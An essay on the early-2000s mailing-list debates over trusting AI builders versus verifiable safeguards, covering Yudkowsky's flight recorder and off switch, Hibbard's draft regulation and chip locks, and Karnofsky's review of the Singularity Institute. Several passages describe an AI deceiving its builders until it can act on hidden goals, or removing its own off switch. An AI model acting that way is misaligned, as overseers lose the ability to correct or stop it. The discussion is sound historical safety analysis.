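# Trust versus verifiable safeguards in building powerful AI

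## What the question is and where it was first argued

When a group sets out to build an artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than any person, people outside the group have to decide whether to trust the builders' intentions and competence or ask for safeguards that somebody else can check. A small circle of futurists and programmers argued over this choice on internet mailing lists from about 2000, long before anyone could build such a system. Anyone who deals with the companies that develop advanced AI now faces the same choice.

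An early case dates from May 2004, when a small American non-profit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told its supporters that it meant to build the world's first artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, which would go on to improve its own design. The development team had two confirmed members, and the Institute was looking for donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts to pay one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a subsistence salary. The executive director, Emerson (2004), wrote in *The SIAI Voice* that the Institute's policy was not to start a project that might endanger humanity's existence until there was proof that the net result would be good for all of humanity. Emerson did not name anyone outside the Institute who would judge the proof, so readers had to trust the staff both to apply the policy honestly and to recognise a bad proof.

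### Good intentions and competence

Trusting the good intentions of people who build AI is different from trusting their competence, and an early statement of the difference appeared in September 2000 on a mailing list called Extropians. Eugen Leitl, a regular contributor, wrote that he would use nuclear weapons on individual AI facilities if they posed a convincing threat. On the morning of 29 September, Yudkowsky (2000) replied in *Eugene's nuclear threat* that scientists and engineers are by and large benevolent, and that he was "willing to trust to good intentions". Within the hour he wrote that the second "to" should have been "their". Yudkowsky (2000) explained in *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat* that he was "not willing to trust *to* good intentions", because the builders would need competence too.

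Believing that someone's intentions are good is different from relying on those intentions alone, since a well-meaning surgeon can still cut the wrong artery. Yudkowsky was fairly confident about the intentions of AI researchers. He was "not screamingly enthusiastic" about the competence of whoever would build the first AI, but he saw no alternative to relying on it, because he thought that any system of coercion would make matters worse.

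When the economist Robin Hanson challenged him that afternoon, Yudkowsky (2000) guessed, in a further *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, that he would find benevolent intentions in about 80% of AI scientists and 70% of people on the street. Neither number came from a survey. He called competence "another issue" and said he would not trust a randomly selected AI researcher to program a safe AI. His message that morning had suggested one solution, which was to trust the competence of any *successful* AI team that showed a basic concern for safety. That works only if a team that can make a machine intelligent can also give it good goals.

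Others in the debate worried about either people's intentions or whether the AI would turn out as intended. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher at the company Webmind, had no big concerns about an AI turning evil from its own motives, but he did worry about evil humans using AI in evil ways. Leitl asked the Institute to reconsider whether it would actually end up with what it was trying to build, a concern that would remain even if everyone there had good intentions. Both remarks appear in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, a message of 2 October by the Institute's director, Atkins (2000).

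An example with invented numbers shows why it matters to separate builders' intentions from their competence. Suppose a safe outcome requires builders who mean well and who succeed in making the AI safe. If the probability that they mean well is 0.95, and the probability that well-meaning builders succeed is 0.30, the chance of a safe outcome is 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.29. Making good intentions certain would raise it only to 0.30, while doubling well-meaning builders' chance of success would raise it to 0.57. If good intentions were the less likely of the two, improving them could help more.

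| Invented case | Good intentions | Competence | Chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence is weak | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| … with perfect intentions | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| … with competence doubled | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Intentions are weak | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| … with perfect competence | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| … with intentions doubled | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

Even strong evidence that a developer is sincere does little to reassure an outsider who doubts its skill, and a brilliant safety team does little to reassure one who doubts its employer's motives. The number of builders also matters. Yudkowsky told Hanson that if the world had to trust a thousand teams to create a thousand AIs, "we'd be doomed". Even if each team independently had a 99% chance of success, the chance that all thousand would succeed would be about 0.004%.

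### What makes a safeguard verifiable

A safeguard is verifiable if someone can check that it exists and works without taking the developer's word for it. The value of the check depends on who does it, what they can see, and what happens if the system fails.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an early Institute document on how to build a benevolent AI, described a "flight recorder". It would log every input to the AI from its first moment, along with the source code, the hardware configuration and the timing of each keystroke, on storage that nobody could overwrite. The log would let developers reconstruct the program's state at any instant and confirm that nothing unrecorded had ever reached it, though this would take a great deal of computing time. A project with less money could keep a readable log of the AI's stream of thought where the AI could not tamper with it, and make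 daily or weekly backups.

The recorder would let a checker see a great deal, but a complete history of a program does not by itself reveal whether its goals are good. Yudkowsky's definition does not specify who the checker is. If only the builders read the log, it helps a careful team catch its own mistakes but gives outsiders no new evidence. For the log to serve as a verifiable safeguard, an independent reader would need a copy of it, enough computing power to replay it, and some way to confirm that the machine in the log is the one running.

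A recorder also doesn't stop anything, so Yudkowsky had a separate feature, "controlled ascent", which would save the AI's state and suspend it if its rate of improvement suddenly jumped. Without a comparable power, such as legal authority to halt the project, an outside inspector can only give advice.

With the invented numbers of 0.95 for intentions and 0.30 for competence, the chance of an unsafe AI is about 0.71. If an outside check catches and stops half of all unsafe systems, the chance that one gets through falls to about 0.36, whether the fault lay in the builders' motives or their skill. If inspectors detect half of the unsafe systems but halt only one in five of those they detect, the chance that one gets through is about 0.64, not much better than with no inspection.

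This calculation leaves out any harm the check itself might do, and Yudkowsky thought in 2000 that force and politics would lower the chance of a good outcome. It also leaves out the risk that the inspectors are dishonest or incompetent. Verification therefore still requires trust, but it can spread that trust over several people who have less reason than the builder to want the system to pass.

### Friendly AI, seed AI and hard takeoff

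The early debaters used their own vocabulary, most of it from Yudkowsky. He used "Friendly AI", with a capital F, to mean an AI that benefits people, does not harm them, and stays that way as it grows more powerful. The term describes the AI's behavior and does not imply that it was given human feelings of friendship. It was also the name of the field that studied how to build such an AI.

A "seed AI" is an AI built to understand and improve its own design, then use the improved design to improve itself again. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) expected a seed AI to enhance itself until it could "decide what to do next". The "Singularity" in the title is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The builders of a seed AI would therefore be making a choice they could not expect to revise, which is why their character and skill drew so much attention.

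The speed of the rise determines how long the others would have to react. In a "hard takeoff" the AI goes from roughly human ability, or less, to far beyond it within hours or days, while in a "soft takeoff" this takes years or decades. *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes Goertzel, who thought the key point in the whole dispute was the division between people who expected a hard takeoff and people who expected a soft one.

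If there is a hard takeoff, anyone who wants to verify a safeguard must finish before the takeoff begins. Yudkowsky assumed this in his design document. He allowed no unrecoverable errors in the first version, and he assumed that an AI with hostile thoughts would probably succeed in hiding them. He called such assumptions "conservative" in the sense that an engineer is conservative when designing a bridge for far more and far heavier traffic than anyone forecasts. He also believed that a hard takeoff was the most likely outcome.

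### The mailing lists and the Institute

The EA Forum post *a double feature on the extropians* describes the Extropians as libertarian technological optimists, most active in the 1990s, and lists Yudkowsky, Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler among their prominent members. Members of their mailing list liked spectacular technology and what Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, called "anarchocapitalistic ethics". He also recorded a repeated complaint that members spent too little time on what to do now. Proposals for government control therefore faced an audience that had little liking for government.

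The question of whom to trust came up there before the Institute existed. In March 1999 a member, Lee Daniel Crocker, jokingly asked whether he would be on both Yudkowsky's list of sane people and his list of dangerous ones. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that neither of them would do anything irrevocable until they had enough superintelligence to arrive at the same truth from any starting point. If that were right, the builder's opinions would hardly matter in the end. But he granted that everyone else had to ask whether a mature superintelligence might still depend on how it began.

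Yudkowsky then started SL4, a mailing list for people who already took such ideas seriously. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale for how startling a future technology is. The first message was sent on 6 February 2000. One early member recalls, in *my recollection of how this all got started*, that general AI was the biggest of the list's many topics. On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated mission until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". So the people arguing for trust in AI's builders were planning to build it themselves. Yudkowsky denied that this was why he argued for trust, and named several others whose benevolence he would trust.

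Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins spoke for the Institute in these exchanges. Leitl, who was interested in molecular circuitry, was their most persistent opponent on the Extropians list. In 2000, he did not expect the danger to become relevant for another two or three decades. Goertzel was building his own AI. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued for regulation on SL4 in 2003.

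The discussion later moved to blogs. Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, with Yudkowsky as a main contributor. Yudkowsky used his posts there as the first material for LessWrong, a community site on human rationality that opened in beta in late February 2009. These dates come from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. The Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013. In January 2026, Mindplex's *An extropian festival* reported a new online debate about AI futures between Yudkowsky and three other veterans of the Extropians list.

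Participants gave several answers over these years. Yudkowsky's answer in 2000 was to rely on builders who understand the danger. Hibbard wanted government inspection and enforceable rules, and warned in Hibbard (2003), *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions. Yudkowsky later sought a design whose outcome would not depend on its builders' character. His reason, given in Yudkowsky (2002), *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, was that any personal influence over humanity's entire future is "undue influence". His best-known attempt, coherent extrapolated volition (2004), is an AI that would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. Another answer was to publish the code so that anyone could inspect it. Leitl (2002), in *Re: Revolting AI*, held that nobody should try to build a seed AI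 while humanity remained so vulnerable.

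## The case for relying on builders who understand the danger

Leitl wanted nobody to build a seed AI, but Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could prevent it. He wrote in *Creating Friendly AI* that even if the United States and most other countries banned the work, computing power would keep growing until a country outside the ban could do it, then a small group, and finally a lone programmer. If somebody was going to build one, he wanted it built by the people who best understood how it could go wrong. He defended that view at length on 10 May 2003, in a reply to Hibbard, who thought the Institute had overlooked politics.

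### Accidents and understanding

Hibbard feared that companies would build AIs to pursue profit and that governments would build them to pursue political and military power. Yudkowsky replied that few people want to destroy the world, and that "the problem is people doing it by accident". He said that people who argued over whose values an AI should have were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". In his view, a company that tried to build a profit-seeking superintelligence would get a machine that didn't do what its owners thought they had asked for, and the owners would die along with everyone else.

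The case for relying on builders who understand the danger assumes that someone could make an AI powerful without knowing how to make it good. *Creating Friendly AI* explains how that might happen. When computing power is scarce, only a brilliant designer can build an AI. As computers improve, a less gifted team can build one with brute-force methods, such as letting programs evolve by trial and error, but working out how to make it benevolent takes as much skill as before. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who could build an AI on an ordinary home computer of 2001 would be vastly smarter than he was and, he hoped, would know far more about Friendly AI.

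He trusted whoever led the field because he expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to cope with the problem of Friendliness. But by his own account, this is less reassuring as hardware improves, because success becomes weaker evidence of a team's understanding. With computing power far beyond what an AI needed, he thought humanity might survive ten competing leading projects but not a hundred. An outsider applying his argument to a particular builder would have to know how much of the builder's success came from insight rather than hardware.

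Hibbard also complained that the Institute's design guidelines left important terms, such as "programmers' intentions", undefined, so that a rich organisation could define them to suit itself. Yudkowsky agreed that the theory was incomplete and that this was alarming. A finished theory, which he did not have, would describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform. But he also thought that no guidelines he could write, however well worded, would make a project safe unless its researchers understood enough to have written the same guidelines themselves.

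*Creating Friendly AI* compared this to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into parts that a programmer can change separately. A programmer who understands the idea can learn from books and teachers how to do it better, but the law can only make one who doesn't understand it write code that looks modular.

An inspector would have the same trouble. Nanotechnology guidelines at the time recommended that a self-copying device encrypt its blueprint, so that any copying error would scramble it, and an inspector could check for that fairly easily. With more effort, an inspector could check whether an AI project had used particular features of Yudkowsky's design. But Yudkowsky saw no way to check whether the programmers had fooled themselves when explaining to the AI why it should hold its values. That mistake might cause a crisis when the AI later examined those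 values.

Yudkowsky conceded that a review board could do some good even if it knew less than the average researcher. If it knew more than the worst of the leading teams, it would make that team safer, but it would also impose its ideas on all the better teams. He preferred to trust the process by which the smartest researchers end up with the most advanced projects. He also wanted people outside a project to judge freely how well it was doing, and thought lists of design features and test problems would help them, as long as nobody treated the lists as sufficient.

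Yudkowsky objected that obeying a law would not guarantee a Friendly AI, but that is a lot to ask of a law. Fire codes don't guarantee that a building won't burn down, and cities are still better off with them. The comparison is less comforting if a single fire would burn down every city at once, which is roughly what he expected from a failed hard takeoff.

### Opponents and coercion

Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he would be astonished if he could get people to understand his method, even if they cooperated wholeheartedly and gave it a lot of time. He saw little hope for people who were only casually agreeable, and wrote that there was "not a chance" of enforcing Friendliness on somebody who opposed it.

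This is a good argument against ordering a hostile company to build a Friendly AI. It is much weaker against ordering the company to stop, since people can shut down a project without understanding Friendliness. But the officials who gave the order would still have to know which projects were dangerous. Yudkowsky thought Hibbard was making six assumptions about AI, including that officials could tell this by looking at a design, and he rejected all six.

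He also expected a ban to make things worse. If countries outlawed AI research, the most advanced project would be more likely to belong to a rogue state or a fringe group that cared less about safety. Researchers would hide their work and could no longer openly share what they learned about Friendliness.

Rules short of a ban worried him for a different reason. Every proposal he had heard for compulsory design features called for something "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", like the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws for his fictional robots. He thought such rules appealed to people because they sounded strong, but that they missed the point, because if an AI stopped wanting to be Friendly, its builders had already failed.

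Yudkowsky's alternative was for people to choose the technology they liked and help advance it, which could do some good before its supporters had won any political power. He recommended independent work on Friendly AI or support for the Institute. That advice suited the Institute, but his prediction about bans could still be right. It concerns how governments and researchers behave, and he gave no examples of earlier bans to support it. Even if it is correct, it shows only that coercion is worse than trusting the leading builders, who could still be very likely to fail.

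### Jones's question about an off switch

In November 2000, Spike Jones, a friendly member of the Extropians list, asked the Institute what it was doing about safety. Jones had noticed that whenever Drexler or Ralph Merkle, another nanotechnology researcher, spoke in public, they talked about safeguards. He wanted to know whether the Institute had technology to "hit the off switch if something goes awry".

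Atkins replied on 6 November that he thought about the danger every day. An off switch was "not currently in the plans", he said, although it might become more possible later. The Institute meant to reduce all possible risks before hitting the "on switch", but its safety work was still at the conceptual stage, or perhaps before it. Atkins thought the Institute was better placed than the people worrying about nanotechnology, because it had perfect control over the initial conditions and could simulate what might happen next. In a postscript he mentioned a competing project, due for completion by about 2003, which the Institute thought had a greater than zero chance of "waking up".

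Putting the effort into safety before the AI starts running makes sense if it will soon be clever enough to stop anyone from switching it off. But controlling the initial conditions, however precisely, helps only if the builders know what those conditions will lead to.

Seven months later, *Creating Friendly AI* did include a kind of off switch, called the controlled ascent feature. Yudkowsky imagined a program that normally made 1,000 improvements to itself in a day. If it made 10,000 without the programmers' approval, they would get an alert. At 50,000 it would stop improving itself, and at 51,000 it would save its state and shut down.

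Yudkowsky called this switch "only a makeshift safeguard". It would miss an AI that made a few enormous improvements instead of many small ones. An AI that could read its own code might also remove the switch, perhaps mistaking it for a bug. A safeguard would work on a more mature AI only if the AI agreed with it. Yudkowsky still wanted every self-improving system to have the switch, partly because it would show that the project had thought about safety. Outsiders could at least look for it, though a careless team could add one as easily as a careful team.

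### Whether skill implies good character

If outsiders can't write adequate rules or depend on an off switch, they also need to know what the builders will want from the AI. Yudkowsky argued in his reply to Hibbard that people able to build a Friendly AI would not keep it for themselves. In his view, anyone who knows how to give an AI any set of values also knows how to give it values that represent humanity fairly. Learning how would take a deep understanding of human morality, and he found it hard to believe that someone with that understanding would use it for something "so small and mean" as profit or military power.

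Yudkowsky added that the person would understand the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game theory problem, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. He thought that anyone who understood it deeply could find a way to cooperate in almost any real situation.

But understanding morality is different from caring about it. A good con artist understands trust very well. People who understand the Prisoner's Dilemma may cooperate because they expect to meet again, or because they can make agreements that bind them both. Both reasons are weaker for somebody who is about to become far more powerful than everyone else. If the skill used to give an AI fair values could also give it selfish ones, the builder's character matters more as that skill improves.

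Yudkowsky did not want a young AI to meddle in the real world at all. If it had to, he thought it might as well do what its programmer said, perhaps with the AI able to veto instructions, because he trusted a programmer more than an infant AI.

His claim is easier to defend as a guess about who would choose this work. There was very little money in Friendly AI in 2003, and a year later the Institute was appealing for money to pay his salary, so a greedy person had easier ways to get rich. That reason for trusting the people in the field no longer holds once the field pays well.

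Hibbard had also pointed out that researchers might not get to decide what their AI was for. He expected wealthy organisations to hire them or buy their ideas, and thought governments might seize the research, as he said they had done with cryptography in the 1970s. Yudkowsky answered that the Institute was a non-profit, that he was not for sale at any price, and that he controlled only his own choices. This may well have been true, but it gave Hibbard no assurance about researchers with employers, such as those at today's AI companies.

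### How an outsider could recognise the skill

Yudkowsky discussed how to judge an expert in an exchange with Goertzel on a mailing list for AI researchers. He was convinced that nobody would get an AI's morality right by accident, but his reasons came from a theory he had not written down, which would take a book to explain. He asked Goertzel to treat him as a distant expert by testing the claims Goertzel could check and, if they held up, giving some weight to the others. The claim he offered for checking was that he had found a flaw in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent.

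Most people rely on doctors in a similar way, but they can also ask how a doctor's other patients are doing. Yudkowsky expected that a builder with the wrong theory would see the AI apparently learning to behave, until it was intelligent enough to deceive the builder and act on its actual goals. A good record before then would therefore prove very little. He also admitted that he couldn't apply his own advice to international politics, where he didn't know which experts were telling the truth and so didn't know what to believe.

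Yudkowsky's own history shows how badly a sincere and confident builder can be wrong. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he described realising in late 2002 what the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have done. He compared his plan to building a gun, loading it and putting it to his own head. He had not really changed course for six years, even after he noticed the problem of Friendly AI, because he did not feel that the future could go wrong. He had meant well throughout and had careful arguments for going ahead at full speed.

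The reply to Hibbard came a few months after this change of mind, and the episode supports the reply's main point, that well-meaning people can plan a catastrophe by mistake. It also casts some doubt on the idea that outsiders should rely on such people. When Atkins told Jones that the Institute would deal with the risks before switching anything on, its main researcher would not realize for another two years that he was not ready to write the code. Only weeks earlier, Leitl had asked the Institute to reassess its project, especially if it used evolutionary methods. Atkins told him that the Institute had no plans to use them and had "got to be the least of your worries".

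Yudkowsky concluded that being a nice person and following the rules of science had not protected him, and that running the best available project would not have either. He had earlier preferred the brightest teams to committees because committees would do worse. His conclusion counts against that part of his earlier case, since a team can be better than any committee and still not be good enough. His new rule was not to proceed until he positively knew it was safe.

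In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, one reader asked Yudkowsky which experts would check his work if he ranked himself above them all, and how he would know they weren't yes-men. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, thought solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that waited for a solution was unlikely to be first. Yudkowsky thought researchers who worried about their rivals would never see how hard the problem was. If both were right, the builders who best understand the danger will probably not build the first powerful AI, and the public will have to rely on somebody else.

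Goertzel meant well, but Yudkowsky completely rejected his competence as a builder of AI. Goertzel had planned to make his AIs compassionate by having their happiness rise when those around them were happy, and he described long discussions of AI morality among the staff at Webmind. After Webmind ran out of money, he worked on Novamente, another attempt at general AI, whose builders had thought about Yudkowsky's ideas. They explained in *Novamente goal system*, a message to the SL4 list, that every concept in the AI's mind got its meaning from all the others. If the AI changed itself a great deal, its idea of Friendliness might therefore change too, and they thought this would be very hard to prevent.

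In January 2005 Yudkowsky wrote that if Novamente ever crossed the finish line, "we all die", and that if he did not believe this he would be working for Goertzel. The Institute nevertheless later made Goertzel its director of research. When a LessWrong reader asked how the argument had ended, Yudkowsky said that each of them was convinced the other was mostly harmless. He said he thought this of Goertzel only because he did not expect him to succeed.

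Goertzel (2010) wrote in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that the Institute's argument made sense if one accepted its premises, which he did not. Novamente never produced a general AI, so the disagreement remained unresolved.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried to judge the Singularity Institute as an outsider. In a transcript from GiveWell (2011), he asked Jaan Tallinn, one of the Institute's supporters, whether "this team, at this time" could build the tools to address the danger or should concentrate on raising awareness. Tallinn wanted them to try building the tools. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) wrote that he saw no specific evidence that the Institute's people were suited to the task.

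Karnofsky found the Institute's arguments weak and its endorsements unimpressive. Its supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no statement from either that agreed with the Institute's specific views. The staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, yet they had passed up chances to test this by achieving something outsiders would recognise. They also seemed to spend most of their time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendliness. In 2009 somebody had stolen $118,803 from the Institute, about 22% of that year's $541,080 budget, and he considered the theft a major failure of hiring or internal controls.

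Karnofsky liked the staff's sincere wish to help the world as much as they could. He still advised donors not to give to the Institute, and thought that withholding money would probably serve its mission better than giving.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently become the Institute's executive director, read a draft and agreed that many of the complaints were correct, especially those about its past organisational competence. He said he was working on them, and Karnofsky counted the admission in the Institute's favour. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) still argued that the Institute was an important place for donors to give. Karnofsky answered that it was fair to compare the Institute with every charity that asks for donations, not only with the few that worked on the same problem.

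The evidence Karnofsky wanted included commercially viable inventions, prestigious awards and endorsements from impressive people. These would have shown that the staff were capable, but a team could earn all of them without knowing how to make a powerful AI safe. He doubted that anyone knew how to do that. He thought switching on the Institute's AI would have a more than 90% chance of causing disaster, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that it was Friendly.

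## The case for inspection and enforceable rules

Karnofsky could advise donors not to fund the Institute, but no outsider could stop a builder that had its own money. Hibbard wanted the public to have that power, through inspectors who answered to an elected government. He argued for this in a critique of the Institute's design guidelines on 9 May 2003 and defended it on SL4 for the rest of the month.

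### Who chooses an AI's values

Hibbard expected superhuman AI to change who held power in society. Wealthy and powerful people would foresee this and try to steer it to protect their positions. The public had generally defended itself against such people through mass movements and elected governments, and he thought it would need to do so again rather than trust individuals' good intentions.

Hibbard accepted that many researchers would want their AI to serve everyone. But he expected the owners to decide whom it served, because the most powerful AIs would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations", not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. If he was right, an outsider who knew that every AI researcher was kind would still not know whom the AI would serve.

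Hibbard later gave an example from his own state in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005). In 1977 George Davida, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device. According to Hibbard, the US government took over the project and threatened Davida with prison if he continued or publicised it, because it wanted to keep reading foreign governments' codes. Hibbard expected the Institute to get the same treatment if it ever built a true AI. The case supports his claim that researchers may not control what happens to their work. But the government that threatened Davida was democratic, and Hibbard wanted to put democratic government in charge of AI.

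Hibbard's distrust of owners also led him to complain about the undefined terms in the Institute's guidelines. A company whose programmers intended the AI to make as much money as possible could claim to have followed the guidelines, and an inspector would have trouble proving otherwise.

In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (26 May 2003), Hibbard compared banning AI, leaving it unregulated and regulating it. He thought a ban was technically impossible and politically unlikely, because people would want the wealth that AI could create. He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1.0, though he gave no calculation. He therefore supported regulation, which he called "the best choice among a set of bad alternatives". He didn't want it to start yet, since no project was anywhere near real intelligence. He expected real intelligence to take decades, and vastly superhuman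 machines to take years or decades more, so governments would have time to act.

### The draft regulation

Yudkowsky's standard reply to people who called for regulation was to ask them to "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. He said that nobody had ever managed this. Hibbard (2003) tried on 29 May, in the same thread, but warned that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement, and that professionals would need to refine his ideas.

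His draft covered any machine that could learn and could perform at least N mathematical operations per second. The machine would have to start with "human happiness" as its only reinforcement value, meaning the thing it is rewarded for producing. Experts in human behavior would train a separate program to measure happiness from people's faces, voices and body language.

Hibbard guessed that N might be about 10^15. He wanted a number high enough to avoid restricting unintelligent uses such as weather forecasting, but low enough to catch anything much more intelligent than a person. The owner of a harmless learning program that needed more speed could ask for an exemption, and inspectors would verify how the owner used the program. Courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

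He proposed two versions of enforcement. In the strict version, only a government project, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs, could develop learning machines above the threshold. Several teams would work on competing designs, and the project's huge resources would draw talented designers away from illegal work. In the milder version, the government would also license private projects and put inspectors inside their design teams. The designers would have to convince the inspectors that their design complied. In both versions, the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee the reviews.

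Hibbard's rule would stop a design that nobody understood, because it put the burden of proof on designers. If inspectors had to prove that a design was dangerous, the same design would go ahead. His rule also gave the decision to somebody outside the project, unlike the Institute's 2004 promise to wait for proof.

Hibbard proposed that police find illegal projects by looking for their people and their chips. An ambitious project needs many experts, and he thought some of them would inform on it because they had been bribed or had fallen out with each other. Chips were sold everywhere, but only a few factories could make them, so a government could require those factories to build a lock into them.

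Hibbard borrowed the idea for the lock from the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA). *Trusted Computing* (2003), a paper from the digital rights group EFF, describes the TCPA as a consortium that wrote specifications for security hardware in personal computers. Hibbard opposed using the technology to enforce copyright, but he wanted something similar in every chip faster than N/M, where M was 1,000 or 10,000. The chip would detect when it was working with many others on one tightly connected problem, and would stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. The government could also ban open sales of these chips and supply them only to inspected computing centers.

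Unlike Yudkowsky's flight recorder, a working lock would stop an uncertified cluster from running, and nobody would have to trust the cluster's owner. Outsiders would still have to trust the factory that made the lock and the inspector who issued the certificate.

### Working through the numbers

M is the number of chips at the speed limit that together reach N. Raising M from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the limit from 10^12 to 10^11 operations per second. The lower limit puts locks in more chips, but it makes evasion harder, because somebody who wanted to reach N using only chips without locks would need more than 10,000 of them instead of more than 1,000.

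| Machine or limit | Operations per second | Compared with N |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold N | 10^15 | 1 |
| Chip limit if M is 1,000 | 10^12 | 1/1,000 |
| Chip limit if M is 10,000 | 10^11 | 1/10,000 |
| Supercomputer Hibbard cited in 2003 | 4 × 10^13 | 1/25 |
| Imagined human-level AI with an efficient program | 10^11 | 1/10,000 |
| Imagined new hardware costing $100 million | 10^30 | 10^15 times N |

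Hibbard thought 10^12 operations per second would be plenty for graphics and sound at home. Experts also expected the chip technology of the time to stop improving at about that speed. If chips kept getting faster anyway, ordinary devices would pass the limit, and the government would have to either raise it or put locks in the devices.

Hibbard's threshold, N, may have been too high. He thought machine intelligence would almost certainly appear first in a facility like the Japanese supercomputer he cited, which performed 4 × 10^13 operations per second. That is one twenty-fifth of N, so if a computer of that speed had been enough for machine intelligence, his rule would not have covered it.

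Hibbard listed some "wild cards" of his own. Goertzel's Novamente might reach human-level intelligence with just 10^11 operations per second, or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire brilliant designers to build an unsafe AI in a remote province of Kazakhstan. If each console performed 10^9 operations per second, a million of them would reach N, but none would need a lock because each would run at a hundredth of even the lower chip limit. Hibbard answered that no plan could cover every contingency and that governments would have to adapt. Speed is much easier to measure than intelligence, but it becomes a worse indicator of danger as programs improve.

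### Screening an AI's teachers

On 11 May, Hibbard (2003) also wrote in the same thread that the teachers of young AIs should be well-adjusted people, that the public should monitor them, and that they should pass the same kind of screening as people who control major weapons.

Screening would make trust in people's intentions partly checkable. A screener can look into someone's past conduct and interview former colleagues instead of relying on the person's own word. But screening cannot establish how someone will behave when offered more power than anyone has ever had, and a well-adjusted person may still be a bad teacher of machines. Hibbard also expected owners to choose an AI's values, but he did not propose screening the owners. His draft regulation called for experts in human behavior to train the happiness detector, and it did not require screening for them either.

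### Regulators, outlaws and other countries

By 26 May Hibbard had collected the list's objections and answered each of them. Some members thought government employees were too stupid to understand AI designs. He called this an ignorant prejudice and pointed to those who had worked on the Manhattan Project and those who were finding cures for diseases. He argued that designers would have to explain their work to the regulators, and that if some clever designers refused, others just as clever would cooperate.

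Yudkowsky's doubt that officials could judge an AI by its design was harder to answer. Hibbard replied that the public already expected officials to judge the designs of nuclear power plants. But nuclear inspectors know what a safe reactor looks like, and nobody in 2003 had that knowledge about superhuman AI. Honest inspectors who demanded proof of safety might have had to refuse every design. The regulation would then have been a ban, which Hibbard himself thought impossible to maintain.

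Others feared that regulation would slow down law-abiding projects and let outlaws win. Hibbard thought the outlaws would be slower, because they would have to hide their large computers, experts and network access. The government could also outspend them. US national income was about $10 trillion a year and the federal budget was $2.3 trillion, and he could easily imagine a safe AI project with a budget on that scale once the public became frightened. His reply is strong if building an AI takes enormous resources, but it fails if someone finds an efficient program like the one in his wild card.

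An outlaw might also use AI to make self-copying nanotechnology that destroyed the world. Hibbard admitted this was possible, but judged that regulation would raise the risk only slightly, while unsafe AI was almost certain without regulation.

He called the possibility that some countries would not regulate AI "a disturbing problem". He replied that non-democracies were gradually disappearing, that democracies were learning to work together, and that their greater wealth might let them build a safe AI first. A plan that depends on dictatorships disappearing in time is not very reassuring. Three days later, the draft regulation added treaties that would prohibit the military use of learning machines above N. International bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would coordinate the inspections, but inspectors of that kind still need governments to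 let them in.

Eventually AIs would design other AIs that no human regulator could understand. Hibbard was willing to trust an AI designed by a safe AI, and suggested that independently designed safe AIs could check each other's work. The safety of later AIs would then depend heavily on the first machines the inspectors approve. If several of those machines shared a mistaken value, they might all approve a successor that had it too.

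### The dispute over democracy

Some people on SL4 did not want voters to have this power. On 21 May Samantha Atkins (2003) wrote that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. On 29 May, after reading Hibbard's draft regulation, Yudkowsky (2003) wrote that "Democracy has known bugs" and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. He presented the draft as an example of the fatal mistakes democracy would predictably make.

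Hibbard replied "Absolutely" when Yudkowsky remarked that history also warned against trusting the good intentions and competence of governments. But Hibbard thought that unsafe AI was certain without a broad political movement, and that people resist changes others force on them. He argued that anyone who respected humanity enough to want a safe future for it should also ask for its consent. He later wrote that the Institute's attitude reminded him of his debates in the 1960s and 1970s with Marxists, who also claimed to serve humanity while despising ordinary people.

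Voters with little technical knowledge still notice when a factory poisons their river, and they can elect someone to change a law that turns out badly. Being able to correct mistakes is less useful if the first serious one kills everyone, as Yudkowsky expected. But if the public is too ignorant to choose a regulator, it is also too ignorant to choose who builds powerful AI, so the builders would in effect choose themselves.

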